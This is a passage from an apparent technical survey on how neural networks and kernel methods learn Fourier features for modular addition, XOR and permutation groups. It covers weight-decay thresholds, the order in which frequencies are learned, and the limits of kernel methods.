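He et al. attribute this last stage to weight decay alone, which cannot be quite right. Their optimizer, AdamW, applies weight decay by multiplying every weight by the same factor, which leaves the relative strengths of the frequencies unchanged. Yet the measured concentration in one frequency, which does not depend on overall scale, kept rising. Some gradient from the loss must still have been counteracting decay in the leading frequencies while the others shrank. The three stages describe one kind of run, and no theorem in the paper predicts when they begin or end.

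### Deriving the waves from the training data

Wang and colleagues object that this analysis assumes waves are relevant to modular addition, because it represents the weights as waves from the start. They begin instead with how often each answer occurs with each input in the training data.

Their network has separate input lists u and v and a smooth activation function, which they approximate near zero by a linear term and a quadratic term. For small weights, the linear term would train the network on any tendency of a number to occur with particular answers. In the full addition table there is no such tendency, because each number occurs exactly once with every answer. The quadratic term depends on both inputs together, and it leaves

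push on u(a) ∝ average over b of v(b) w(a + b) − (average of v) × (average of w).

At p = 3, for example, the gradient update to u(1) is proportional to (v(0)w(1) + v(1)w(2) + v(2)w(0))/3 minus the product of the averages of v and w. The data affect this update only by pairing each b with its answer, b + 1 mod 3. This pairing is a shift matrix, so the update splits into independent parts when we write the weights as sums of waves.

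The objection does not undermine the equations of He and colleagues. Any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, so choosing those coordinates assumes nothing about the result, and they derived the independence of the frequencies from the equations. Starting from the data has the advantage that the same procedure could suggest coordinates for a task whose solution nobody knows yet.

The derivation also predicts which activation functions should work. Tanh has no quadratic term at zero, so it should not produce this push. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, tanh networks generalized very poorly, while squaring and ReLU networks generalized well with suitable weight decay.

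One experiment tested the predicted winners directly in a small network with p = 7 and 50 neurons, using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The network was trained twice from the same starting weights, once with the exact gradient and once with the simplified one. About half the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and 93% of those had the same dominant frequency in both runs. With three frequencies available, chance agreement would be about a third. The sample is only about 25 neurons, but the comparison tests the outcome of the competition after the early stage.

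### Weight decay as a threshold

Let U, V and W be complex numbers that record the size and phase of one frequency in the three weight lists. (Here W keeps the ordinary sign of its phase.) With weight decay of strength λ, Wang and colleagues obtain

dU/dt = C W V̄ − λU, dV/dt = C W Ū − λV, dW/dt = C U V − λW,

where a bar reverses the phase and C is a constant set by the data and the activation function. Without the λ terms, these are the growth and alignment equations for separate input weights.

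If the phases align and all three sizes equal r, the equations reduce to dr/dt = Cr² − λr. The growth term is quadratic in r and the decay term is linear, so the frequency's size grows if r is above λ/C and shrinks if r is below it.

For unequal sizes and imperfect phases, Wang and colleagues let s* be the time at which the frequency would diverge with C = 1 and no weight decay. They show that it still diverges with weight decay only if

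s* < C/λ.

Weight decay has the same effect as running the original equations on a clock that gradually slows down and stops at C/λ. A frequency that needs half of the available time diverges at 0.69/λ instead of 0.5/λ, and one that needs more than the available time never diverges. Weight decay can therefore prevent a neuron from developing, but it does not change which frequency leads in the neuron, because the order of the divergence times stays the same.

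Wang and colleagues saw this kind of selection in a network of 2,000 GELU neurons at p = 113. They trained it on 80% of the table and replaced 10% of the training labels with random ones. Most neurons shrank toward zero, and the few that grew had most of their strength at one frequency. The overall result depended strongly on λ:

| Weight decay λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Memorized correct and random labels, 0% on held-out pairs |
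| 0.0001 | Almost 100% on correct labels, random labels and held-out pairs |
| 0.0005 | Generalized and forgot the random labels |
| 0.001 | Failed to converge |

The threshold suggests how weight decay could remove weak frequencies in the second stage of grokking, since a strong frequency can keep growing at a decay rate that eliminates a weak one. But the equations hold only for small weights, so they may not apply to this stage, which begins after the network has fitted its training data.

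Missing entries and random labels do not change the average direction of the early push. If a fraction q of the labels is random, the predicted push shrinks by the factor 1 − q, so 10% noise also lowers the largest weight decay that a given frequency can survive by 10%. Each training set adds random deviations from this average. Wang and colleagues bound the variance of these deviations, but the bound does not show that they are negligible. The activation's linear term contributes deviations proportional to the size of the weights, while the useful push is proportional to the square of that size, so these deviations are larger relative to the push when the weights are very small. The measured gradients were still close to the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction.

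The network starts to fit random labels sooner than correct ones. Two examples that share an input number and a label reinforce each other. Correctly labelled examples that share one number never share a label, because changing the other number always changes the sum, whereas random labels sometimes match. When Wang and colleagues replaced the random labels with a wrong rule that also avoids such matches, the network no longer always fit the wrong labels first.

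### A prediction for XOR

XOR compares two binary numbers and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 is 101 and 3 is 011, so 5 XOR 3 is 110, or 6. Fixing one number a again gives a matrix that pairs each b with a XOR b. These matrices are not shifts, and their shared eigenvectors are not sine and cosine waves.

For the numbers 0 to 3, XOR with 1 swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, while XOR with 2 swaps 0 with 2 and 1 with 3. Four lists keep their form under every such swap, up to a change of sign:

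(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

The Hadamard basis for the numbers 0 to 63 consists of 64 lists, one for each subset of their six binary digits. A list's entry for a number is 1 if an even number of the digits in its subset are ones, and −1 if an odd number are. Wang and colleagues predicted that a network trained on XOR over these numbers would develop neurons with one Hadamard list each.

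Within 200 passes through the data, the network developed neurons with more than 70% of their strength on a single Hadamard list, the same one in all three sets of weights. These were also the neurons that grew, and accuracy on held-out pairs rose as they appeared.

This counts against the idea that networks generally prefer smooth waves, since most Hadamard lists jump repeatedly between 1 and −1. It does not distinguish the explanation based on data statistics from the one based on symmetry, because XOR is the operation of a commutative group and the symmetry argument picks out the same 64 lists. Distinguishing them would require a task whose data statistics share a set of eigenvectors that does not come from any group symmetry.

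## Changing the input encoding changes the order in which frequencies are learned

One-hot inputs contain every frequency equally, so the random starting weights determine which one grows in each neuron. When an encoding contains some frequencies more strongly than others, it can determine the order in which the network learns them. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues predicted that a network trained from very small weights would learn the frequencies in its encoding in decreasing order of strength, and a small quadratic network did so. The theory behind the prediction simplifies training in several ways.

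### Encoding numbers with a template

Any list of p numbers can serve as a template, and the number a is encoded as the template shifted a places. With p = 7 and the template (2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), 0 is encoded as the template itself and 1 as (1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The template (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) gives the one-hot encoding. The network receives the encodings of a and b and must output the encoding of a + b, so the template determines the targets as well as the inputs. Kunin and colleagues train on the full table with a squared loss, after subtracting the template's average from each of its entries.

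Let Xₖ be the size of the template's Fourier coefficient at frequency k, which is p/2 times the amplitude of the template's wave at that frequency. A one-hot template has Xₖ = 1 at every frequency. If a neuron's input weights form a wave of frequency k and amplitude A, its summed input from the number a is a wave in a with amplitude A·Xₖ. Weights of a given amplitude therefore have a larger effect at frequencies that are strong in the encoding.

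### Dormant and active neurons

When all the weights are close to zero, so is the network's output. Kunin and colleagues call a neuron dormant while its weights are too small to affect the output noticeably, and active once they are large enough. Every neuron starts out dormant.

The residual is the target minus the output of the active neurons. A dormant neuron's utility is the dot product between its output and the residual, averaged over the whole table. It is high when the neuron's output points in the same direction as the residual. Dormant neurons barely change the residual, so each one increases its own utility independently.

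A quadratic neuron's output grows with the cube of its length r, the length of its three weight lists joined together. If U is its utility when rescaled to length 1, and its direction stays fixed, then under gradient flow

dr/dt = 3Ur².

The quantity 1/r therefore falls at the constant rate 3U. For a neuron that starts at r = 0.01, 1/r must fall from 100 to 1. Halfway through that time, the neuron's length is only 0.02, and after 90% of the time it is 0.09. The loss stays almost flat for most of that time and then drops abruptly.

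Once a neuron is active, it and the other active neurons adjust their weights together to reduce the squared loss, computed without the dormant neurons. When the weights settle, the residual has changed, and so has the utility of every still-dormant neuron. The two stages then repeat. The method that gives *Alternating Gradient Flows* its name follows this cycle and predicts that the loss alternates between plateaus and drops.

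### Why the utility peaks on one frequency

The utility of a single neuron is nearly the same sum that Morwani and colleagues maximized in the margin theorem. With Aₖ, Bₖ and Cₖ as the amplitudes of the neuron's three weight lists, an odd modulus and no active neurons yet,

U = ½ Σ Xₖ³ Aₖ Bₖ Cₖ cos(φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w − φₓ),

where φₓ is the phase of the template's wave at frequency k. The encoding adds the factor Xₖ³ and shifts the phase rule by φₓ.

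As in the margin theorem, the utility is highest when every cosine equals 1 and all the neuron's energy is at one frequency. For a neuron of length 1, the highest utility is

√(2/27) · Xₖ³ / p^(3/2)

at the frequency with the largest Xₖ.

The utility has a local maximum at every frequency in the encoding, and the encoding determines how high each one is. Suppose all of a neuron's energy is at a weaker frequency. Moving a small share ε of it to the strongest frequency lowers the utility by an amount proportional to ε and raises it by an amount proportional to ε^1.5, which is smaller when ε is small. Kunin and colleagues state that the utility has no local maxima other than the one at the strongest frequency, which therefore cannot be right.

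Starting weights still affect which frequency comes to dominate a neuron. If two frequencies both start with aligned phases and equal amplitudes across the three lists, each grows at a rate proportional to Xₖ³ times the square of its amplitude, where Xₖ is that frequency's coefficient. A frequency with half the coefficient of another must start with more than eight times the amplitude to dominate. This is unlikely but possible with random weights.

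### The test with three waves

Kunin and colleagues trained a network of 18 quadratic neurons at p = 20, with a template made of three cosine waves. The Fourier coefficients were 10, 5 and 2.5 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5, corresponding to amplitudes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Learning a frequency removes Xₖ²/p from the loss, so the theory predicts the height of each plateau without fitted constants. It also gives a lower bound, proportional to 1/Xₖ³, on when each frequency can appear.

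| Frequency | Coefficient | Drop in the loss | Loss after the drop | Earliest time, relative to frequency 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5.00 | 1.56 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 64 |

The initial loss is 6.56, so the first frequency accounts for 76% of it and the last for only 5%.

The trained network learned frequency 1 first, then 3, then 5, as predicted. A numerical run of the two-stage method from the same starting weights closely matched how the strength of each frequency in the network's output changed over time. Each neuron ended up with one dominant frequency.

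Within each group of neurons that shared a frequency, the phases were spread out, which is necessary for the unwanted waves to cancel. Six neurons can cancel these waves exactly, for instance with output phases 60° apart, so eighteen neurons are just enough for three frequencies. Tian's algebra also gave six neurons per frequency for one-hot inputs.

### What the test shows about cause

Most evidence on Fourier features comes from examining networks after training. Kunin and colleagues instead changed the data in a way that should alter the order in which frequencies are learned, and predicted the result.

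The multiplication symmetry of modular addition rules out a general preference for smooth waves as the explanation for this order. Such a preference would fit this run, because the strongest wave also had the lowest frequency and the weakest had the highest. But multiplying every position by 7 modulo 20 turns frequency 1 into 7 and 3 into 1, and leaves 5 unchanged. Rearranging the positions this way does not change the distribution of the network's random starting weights, so a network trained on the rearranged template should learn frequency 7 first and frequency 1 second.

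The test does not separate the effect of the inputs from that of the targets. Two of the three factors in Xₖ³ come from the encodings of a and b, and the third comes from the encoding of the answer. If only the inputs used the template and the targets were one-hot, the calculation would give Xₖ². Frequency 1's advantage over frequency 3 would fall from eightfold to fourfold, but the predicted order would be the same.

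The test is also weaker evidence about why neurons form waves than about the order in which frequencies are learned. The template contained only three of the ten possible frequencies. Input weights at the other seven had no effect on the output and received no gradient, so a neuron could respond at only those three frequencies.

### Why one-hot inputs give no fixed order

For one-hot inputs and an odd modulus, every Xₖ is 1, so all the peaks of the utility are equally high and every frequency removes the same amount of loss. The order in which frequencies are learned therefore depends on the starting weights, as in the competition that He et al. and Wang et al. describe. With an even modulus, the one exception is frequency p/2, whose wave alternates between 1 and −1 and whose utility peak is √2 times as high as the others.

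*Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) proves how the random order arises in a related network. Its neurons multiply their two inputs instead of squaring the sum, and its weights are complex numbers, so a single neuron can learn a whole frequency. The starting weights determine when each neuron would grow large at each frequency if nothing else interfered. As the starting weights shrink to zero, training matches neurons to frequencies in the order of these times, earliest first, skipping any pair whose neuron or frequency is already matched.

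Suppose there are two neurons and two frequencies, with these clocks:

| | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Neuron B | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Neuron A learns frequency 1 at time 1.0. The next two clocks have no effect, because frequency 1 and neuron A are both taken. Neuron B learns frequency 2 at time 3.0, even though neuron A could have learned it much sooner.

The theorem also covers targets with unequal coefficients. A larger coefficient shortens the clocks for its component, but the starting weights still influence the order. If there are fewer neurons than components, the network is not guaranteed to learn the largest ones. The order in the three-wave test is therefore best understood as a strong tendency, which becomes stronger as the gaps between the coefficients grow.

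With many equally strong frequencies, the steps are too small and too close together to see. Yarotsky and colleagues proved that if the numbers of neurons and frequencies grow in proportion, the loss as a function of suitably rescaled time approaches a smooth curve that depends only on their ratio. The loss of their trained network with p = 128 and 128 neurons closely followed this curve.

Ordinary networks have real weights, which complicates the process. Such a network needs three multiplying neurons to fit one frequency exactly. (A squaring network needs two neurons for each product, so it again needs six.) In a run with p = 5 and seven neurons, learning each of the two nonzero frequencies reduced the loss in three steps, by 10%, 20% and 10% of its initial value. The steps for the two frequencies alternated. Yarotsky and colleagues conjecture that this pattern is general. If they are right,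 a network with one-hot inputs can start learning a second frequency before it finishes the first.

### Longer sums and other groups

In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti and colleagues extended the method to sequences of k elements from any finite group. Modular addition of k numbers is one case. Another is performing several rotations and reflections of a triangle in a row, where the order matters. The network has one hidden layer and a polynomial activation function of degree k.

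For modular addition, the highest utility at a frequency is now proportional to Xₖ raised to the power of the number of inputs plus one. Doubling Xₖ multiplies the utility by 8 for two inputs and by 64 for five, so the order in which frequencies are learned should be clearer for longer sums.

For other groups, the network learns one irreducible representation at a time instead of one frequency. Some of these representations consist of n × n matrices with n greater than 1. For a one-hot encoding, the highest utility of a representation in real matrices is proportional to

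1 / n^((k−1)/2).

The formula favors representations with small matrices, especially for longer sequences. The six rotations and reflections of a triangle have one nontrivial representation that uses single numbers, which record whether a move includes a reflection, and one that uses 2 × 2 matrices. The matrix representation has 71% of the single-number representation's utility for sequences of two moves and 25% for sequences of five.

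Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on this group for k = 2 to 5. The delay between learning the first representation and the second grew with k, as predicted. But they used larger starting weights for longer sequences and a different learning rate for k = 2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

The drawback of a single hidden layer is its width. Each neuron applies its activation to the sum of all k inputs, while the task needs their product. For two inputs, a difference of two squares provides it. For k inputs, isolating the product takes 2^(k−1) different powers, and an algebraic theorem shows that no smaller number is enough. Marchetti and colleagues construct an exact solution to modular addition with (k + 1) · 2^(k−1) neurons per frequency. This is fewer than in the maximum-margin construction of Li and colleagues, though that network also has to maximize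 the margin:

| Inputs k | Neurons per frequency, exact fit | Neurons per frequency, maximum margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 | 40 | 128 |
| 5 | 96 | 512 |
| 6 | 224 | 2,048 |

The formula was compared with 2,205 training runs, covering moduli from 2 to 22, widths from 18 to 378 and sums of two to six numbers. Each run stopped when the loss had fallen by 99.9% or after a million steps. The width needed for near-perfect learning grew roughly as the formula predicts, but some narrower networks also did well by finding partial solutions. The evidence is weakest for sums of six numbers, where even the widest networks had enough neurons for the exact construction only at moduli 2 and 3.

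Networks with more steps or layers can avoid this growth because addition is associative. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time and reuses the same weights, can add each new number to a running total, so its width does not depend on how many numbers it adds. For six numbers modulo 7, the recurrent construction needs 18 neurons, while a network with a single hidden layer needs 672. A deep network can instead add neighboring pairs in parallel, so eight numbers take three layers.

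These solutions were built by hand, and no one has proved that gradient descent finds them. Marchetti and colleagues offer partial evidence that it does, from recurrent networks trained to add pairs of numbers, with each coordinate wrapping around separately. The networks learned one representation at a time, and the weights that carried information from one step to the next mostly kept the representations apart, as in the construction.

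### What the limit of tiny starting weights leaves out

The staircase is exact only in the limit where the starting weights go to zero. Kunin and colleagues proved that their two-stage method matches gradient flow in that limit, but only for a simple linear model. For the quadratic network, the evidence for the match comes from simulations.

The limit also does not cleanly separate the two stages, alignment and growth. In networks of degree 2, a dormant neuron's direction settles far faster than the neuron grows. Quadratic networks have degree 3, and shrinking their starting weights slows both processes by the same factor. A neuron may therefore spend much of its dormant period turning toward a peak, which is why the predicted times are only lower bounds. Marchetti and colleagues restore the separation in their theory by giving each neuron a learning rate that rises as its weights shrink,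 which ordinary gradient descent does not do.

Kunin and colleagues also argue that neurons that have just become active keep their frequency while they reduce the loss, which is a simplification. The network's output can contain unwanted waves in 2a, and multiplying such a wave by a neuron's own wave in a produces a wave with three times the neuron's frequency. Until the unwanted waves cancel, they can push the neuron away from its original frequency. In the later work, Marchetti and colleagues assume that frequencies stay constant. In their measurements, this assumption held more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

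The activation function also affects how a network learns frequencies. The theory requires the function's Taylor expansion around zero to include a term of degree k, where k is the number of inputs. For two inputs this is a quadratic term, which GELU has and tanh lacks. When Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with each activation on modular addition, the GELU network learned frequencies in much the same way as one with a polynomial activation, while the tanh network appeared to learn several at once.

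Finally, the theory assumes a squared loss, training on every possible input and no weight decay. It therefore has no stage in which the network memorizes some pairs and fails on others, and it does not explain grokking. It also does not specify how small the starting weights must be for a given modulus. Yarotsky and colleagues leave this question open even for their simpler network, because a larger modulus brings the clocks closer together and makes their order easier to disturb.

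## Kernel methods: Fourier structure without a neural network

The explanations so far concern neurons trained by gradient descent. Kernel methods have no hidden neurons, so they can show which parts of a neural network are necessary for learning Fourier structure. With one-hot inputs, a kernel method that fixes its measure of similarity in advance must be trained on a large share of the modular addition table to reach a low error. One that adapts its measure of similarity to the training data can generalize from about a quarter of the table, and the structure it learns consists of waves.

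### Prediction from fixed similarities

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. A kernel method scores a new input x by adding up its similarities to the n training inputs, each with its own weight:

f(x) = λ₁K(x, x₁) + … + λₙK(x, xₙ)

Kernel regression sets the weights λ so that the scores match the training targets. The targets affect only these weights, while the kernel stays fixed.

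The Gaussian kernel, for example, is exp(−d²/L), where d is the distance between the two inputs and L is a constant. For one-hot pairs, d² is 0 if the pairs are identical, 2 if they differ in one position and 4 if they differ in both. With L = 2.5, the similarities are 1, 0.45 and 0.20. Renaming all the numbers at random would not change these similarities.

For addition, these similarities are misleading. The pairs most similar to (5, 4) share its 5 or its 4, so none of them has the same answer. When kernel regression with this kernel is trained on every entry of the p = 7 table except 5 + 4, it gives the right answer, 2, a score of −0.11 and each of the six wrong answers a score of 0.18.

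### Why a very wide network can act like a kernel method

When a network's weights move only slightly, its output changes almost linearly with them. A training step on the input x′ then changes the output at x in proportion to the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at x and x′. This dot product is called the neural tangent kernel. In a very wide network, tiny changes to many weights are enough to fit the training data. The gradients barely change, so the network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. This stage of training is called the kernel regime.

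In *Why Do You Grok?* (2024), Mohamadi, Li and colleagues analyzed the kernel regime for quadratic networks, using two versions of the task. In the classification version, the network takes a pair (a, b) and scores every possible answer, which gives p² possible examples. In the regression version, it takes a triple (a, b, c) and must output p if a + b = c and 0 otherwise, which gives p³. They proved that the tangent kernel can fit n random triples perfectly if the network's width is at least n/p times a logarithmic factor. A network that wide can therefore memorize its training data without leaving the kernel regime.

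### How much of the table a fixed kernel needs

The proof that such a learner cannot generalize from little data starts with a symmetry. The earlier argument about multiplying every number by r applies to any renaming, even one that permutes the first numbers, the second numbers and the answers separately. So, averaged over random initializations and training sets, the learner does exactly as well on modular addition as on a randomly scrambled version of it.

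Ordinary gradient descent and Adam also have this symmetry and can train networks that generalize, so the symmetry alone does not prevent learning. The limit comes from combining it with a fixed kernel. Every prediction of a kernel method is a combination of the n functions K(x, xᵢ), which do not depend on the training targets. To do well on average, the same n functions must be able to approximate nearly all the scrambled tables.

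To calculate how much they can capture, we write a scrambled table as a list of p³ entries, with a 1 for every correct triple and a 0 for the rest. The list contains p² ones, so its squared length is p². Its average value is 1/p, and this constant part has a squared length of p. All the scrambled tables share the constant part, so a single function can capture it. Averaged over all the tables, the remaining squared length of p² − p is spread evenly over (p − 1)³ independent directions, so each additional function captures at most p/(p − 1)² on average.

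From this, Mohamadi and colleagues obtain a lower bound on the total squared error over all triples:

error ≥ p² · (1 − 1/p − (n/p³) · e^(2/(p − 1)))

Predicting 0 everywhere gives an error of p². In the classification version, each training pair provides p triples, so with n pairs the fraction n/p³ becomes n/p².

When trained on 30% of the p = 113 table, as in Nanda and colleagues' experiments, a fixed kernel has at least 69% of the error of predicting 0 everywhere. It needs at least 48% of the table to reach half the error of predicting 0. For large p, this lower bound on the error approaches the share of the table missing from the training data. A learner that memorized its training pairs and output 0 for everything else would have the same error, so a fixed kernel can do hardly any better than memorizing.

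The bound applies to squared error, not accuracy. A network that scores every right answer 0.01 and every wrong one 0 has a large squared error but perfect accuracy. Mohamadi and colleagues leave open whether a similar bound holds for accuracy. Their theorem also has to exclude kernels chosen after seeing the data, because any learning algorithm can be rewritten as a kernel method if the kernel may depend on the data.

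### Less data with small weights

Once a network leaves the kernel regime, it can generalize from less data if its weights stay small. Mohamadi and colleagues measure size by the largest single weight. In the regression version, they consider a quadratic network with at least 8p neurons that fits n random triples exactly, with a largest weight within a constant factor of the smallest possible. With high probability, its error relative to predicting 0 everywhere is at most about

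constant · (p²/n) · log³ n.

Slightly more than p² of the p³ triples are therefore enough, a share that shrinks roughly as 1/p. In the classification version, p^(5/3) of the p² pairs are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if the width is proportional to p and the margin is close to the largest possible for weights of that size.

Their experiments with moduli from 113 to 613 supported this growth rate. A set of 2p^(5/3) pairs makes up 41% of the table at p = 113 and 24% at p = 613.

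The theorem guarantees generalization but does not show that the network uses waves. The proof uses waves only to construct an example of a solution with small weights, a network of 8p neurons with no weight larger than 1. Mohamadi and colleagues based this network partly on Gromov's formulas, though they remark that gradient descent did not seem to find Gromov's solution in their runs.

They attribute grokking to a late exit from the kernel regime. In their networks, the tangent kernel hardly changed until the training data were fitted, then changed a lot. Smaller initial weights slowed training but shortened or removed the delay before generalization, because the weights had to grow substantially before the network could fit the data at all.

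### A kernel that learns from the data

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, studied modular arithmetic with recursive feature machines (RFMs), which adjust a kernel to the training data. With the Gaussian kernel, an RFM measures distance with a matrix M:

d² = (x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)

At first M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

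1. Fit the training data exactly by kernel regression, using the current M.
2. Replace M with the square root of the predictor's average gradient outer product (AGOP).

The gradients in the second step are with respect to the inputs, not the weights. If the predictor's scores are f₁, f₂ and so on, the AGOP is a matrix with the entries

Gᵢⱼ = average over the training inputs of Σ (∂f_c/∂xᵢ)(∂f_c/∂xⱼ),

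where the sum runs over the answers c. Suppose a predictor has the single output 3x₁ + x₂. Its gradient is (3, 1) everywhere, so the AGOP has rows (9, 3) and (3, 1). With this matrix, moving an input by (1, −3) adds no distance, which is appropriate because it does not change the output either. The second step therefore stretches the input space in directions that affect the predictions and shrinks it in directions that don't.

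RFMs also generalize late. At p = 61, the training error was zero at every iteration, because kernel regression fits the data exactly. With the quadratic kernel, (xᵀMx′)², accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near zero for the first eight iterations and then rose sharply to 100%. *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) reports 100% accuracy at the same modulus after training on a random half of the table. At p = 97, Mallinar and colleagues found that accuracy rose steeply once the training data covered about 25% of the table.

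### Circulant blocks and waves

The input has 2p positions, p for each number, so M consists of four p × p blocks. After training on addition, Mallinar and colleagues found that it had approximately this form:

```
M  =  A  Cᵀ
      C  A
```

The blocks A compare positions within one number and have one value on the diagonal and another everywhere else. The block C links the two numbers and is circulant, so its entries are constant along diagonals that wrap around the edges, as in

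```
2 5 1
1 2 5
5 1 2
```

A matrix made of such blocks is called block-circulant. The paper also uses this term for blocks that are constant along the opposite diagonals. The variation along the diagonals of C fell almost linearly over the first ten iterations, although accuracy did not improve for most of that time.

C cannot turn one frequency into another because waves are the eigenvectors of every circulant matrix. Each entry of C depends only on the difference between its row and column numbers, so we can write it as a sum of cosines of that difference. If the entries are instead constant along the opposite diagonals, the cosines depend on the sum of the two numbers. In both cases, C links the two inputs at each frequency separately.

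Mallinar and colleagues proved a closer connection in a simplified setting. They apply the quadratic kernel to the full table, with a separate M for each answer. In each M, A is zero and C is a shift matrix, reversed for addition. The fitted predictor takes the Fourier transform of both inputs, multiplies the transforms frequency by frequency and transforms the product back. (For inputs that are not one-hot, it also adds a term that is the same for every answer.) An actual RFM uses one M for all answers and trains on only part of the table, so the theorem shows that circulant features can produce the Fourier algorithm, but not that a trained RFM uses it.

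For modular multiplication, the blocks of M had no visible pattern at first. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime p are all powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. Multiplying two powers adds their exponents, so multiplication becomes addition modulo p − 1. When Mallinar and colleagues reordered the rows and columns by exponent, the circulant pattern appeared.

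### Supplying circulant features in advance

To test whether this structure is enough for generalization, Mallinar and colleagues supplied it before training. At p = 61, they filled the first column of C with random numbers between 0 and 1 and shifted it to produce the other columns. An ordinary Gaussian kernel machine, given inputs transformed by the resulting M, generalized without learning any features and did better than an RFM that had to learn them.

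The lower bound of Mohamadi and colleagues does not apply here, because a circulant C contains the cyclic order of the numbers, so renaming the numbers can change the kernel. The particular frequencies matter little, because a random circulant matrix almost always contains all of them, with random sizes and phases.

The same transformation helped neural networks. A quadratic network trained on 17.5% of the table reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs within several hundred passes through the data. With plain one-hot inputs, it did not reach that accuracy in 3,000 passes.

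A kernel method can therefore generalize from a modest share of the table only if information about the cyclic order comes from the training data or from whoever designs the inputs. A learner can extract this information from the data without hidden neurons or gradient descent on weights. RFMs also have no weight decay, so the three-stage account of delayed generalization by He and colleagues cannot apply to every learner that generalizes late.

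Weight decay may still matter in neural networks because of its effect on features. Mallinar and colleagues trained quadratic networks on 40% of the table at p = 61 with plain stochastic gradient descent. The networks failed to generalize without a penalty, but they generalized with either weight decay or a penalty on the sum of the AGOP's diagonal entries, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to the inputs.

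Mallinar and colleagues also dispute that grokking requires a transition out of the kernel regime. An RFM's first iteration uses a fixed kernel and generalizes badly, which is consistent with the lower bound. But M starts to change immediately, so generalization can come late without a long period of fixed features. The transition could still explain grokking in the networks that Mohamadi and colleagues studied, whose tangent kernels stayed nearly constant until the networks fitted the training data.

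### Which parts of the Fourier finding are missing

An RFM has no hidden neurons, so it cannot show why each neuron in a network settles on one frequency. Comparing its M with a network's weights does not help. Mallinar and colleagues multiplied the transpose of a trained network's input-weight matrix by the matrix itself. For addition, the product was block-circulant and had a correlation of 0.955 with the square root of the network's AGOP. But this product stays the same if we replace the neurons with rotated mixtures of one another, so neurons with one frequency each can give the same matrix as neurons with many.

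Phase alignment has no counterpart either, because an RFM has no neuron with input and output weights whose phases could match.

Unlike the transformers of Nanda and colleagues, RFMs also do not use only a handful of frequencies. One frequency is enough to solve the task in principle. A predictor that used only one would depend on only four directions in the input space, a cosine and a sine for each number, so its AGOP would have rank 4. Mallinar and colleagues found that the matrices learned by RFMs, and by the neural networks they trained, did not have low rank.

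Finally, an RFM depends on irregularities in its training data that break the symmetry between the two inputs. Tomàs and colleagues trained one with the Gaussian kernel at p = 61 on every pair except those of the form (a, a), and accuracy on the held-out pairs was 0%. Moving one random training pair to the held-out set raised it to 98%. (With the quadratic kernel, moving 200 pairs raised it to 91%.) When they always moved (a, b) together with (b, a), which preserved the symmetry, accuracy stayed near zero however many pairs they moved.

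In the extreme case, the training data is the full table. The algorithm has no randomness, so M keeps any symmetry of the training data. The full table stays the same if we shift the first numbers by one amount, the second numbers by another, and the answers to match. M must therefore be unchanged by both shifts, so all the entries of C are equal and C contains no waves. Neural networks do learn waves from the full table, because their random starting weights break the symmetry.

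## Other groups as a test of the symmetry explanation

A modular addition table is the multiplication table of a cyclic group, and sine and cosine waves are that group's irreducible representations. If the symmetry of the task determines the features, a network trained on another group's table should learn that group's representations. Networks trained on XOR did so, but XOR is commutative, like addition. Permutations are a harder test because the order in which they are composed matters and some of their irreducible representations consist of matrices. Networks trained on permutations also build their weights from these matrices, although researchers have disagreed about how the networks use them.

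### Permutations of three objects

The six ways to rearrange three objects in a row form the group S₃, which is also the group of rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle. The result of combining two rearrangements can depend on their order. Let s swap the first two positions and t the last two. Applying t and then s turns ABC into ACB and then CAB, while applying s and then t gives BAC and then BCA.

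Each permutation rearranges lists of three numbers, so it has a 3 × 3 matrix:

```
      0 1 0            1 0 0
s  =  1 0 0      t  =  0 0 1
      0 0 1            0 1 0
```

This representation splits into smaller ones. Every permutation leaves constant lists unchanged and turns lists that sum to zero into other lists that sum to zero. The zero-sum lists form a plane. With (1, −1, 0)/√2 and (1, 1, −2)/√6 as its axes, the two swaps become

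```
s  =  −1  0      t  =  0.5     0.866
       0  1            0.866  −0.5
```

Both matrices are reflections. The product st is a rotation by a third of a turn, and ts is the same rotation in the opposite direction, so the product depends on the order in which the matrices are multiplied.

S₃ has two other irreducible representations. The trivial representation assigns 1 to every permutation. The sign representation assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest. Any list with one number per permutation is a linear combination of the constant list, the sign list and the four lists formed by the entries of the 2 × 2 matrices. Decomposing a list this way is the group's version of the Fourier transform. A neuron whose weights all come from one irreducible representation is the counterpart of a single-frequency neuron.

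The counterpart of the cosine score is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. To score a candidate c for the product ab, take the trace of the matrix for abc⁻¹, which is the identity only if c is right:

| abc⁻¹ | Sign | Two-dimensional matrix | Trace | Sign + 2 × trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1 | No change | 2 | 5 |
| One of three swaps | −1 | Reflection | 0 | −1 |
| One of two cyclic shifts | 1 | A third of a turn | −1 | −1 |

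Weighting each representation by its dimension gives all the wrong answers the same score, as summing all the cosines did for modular addition. The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ, so for modular addition the trace is twice the cosine score.

### Representations in trained networks

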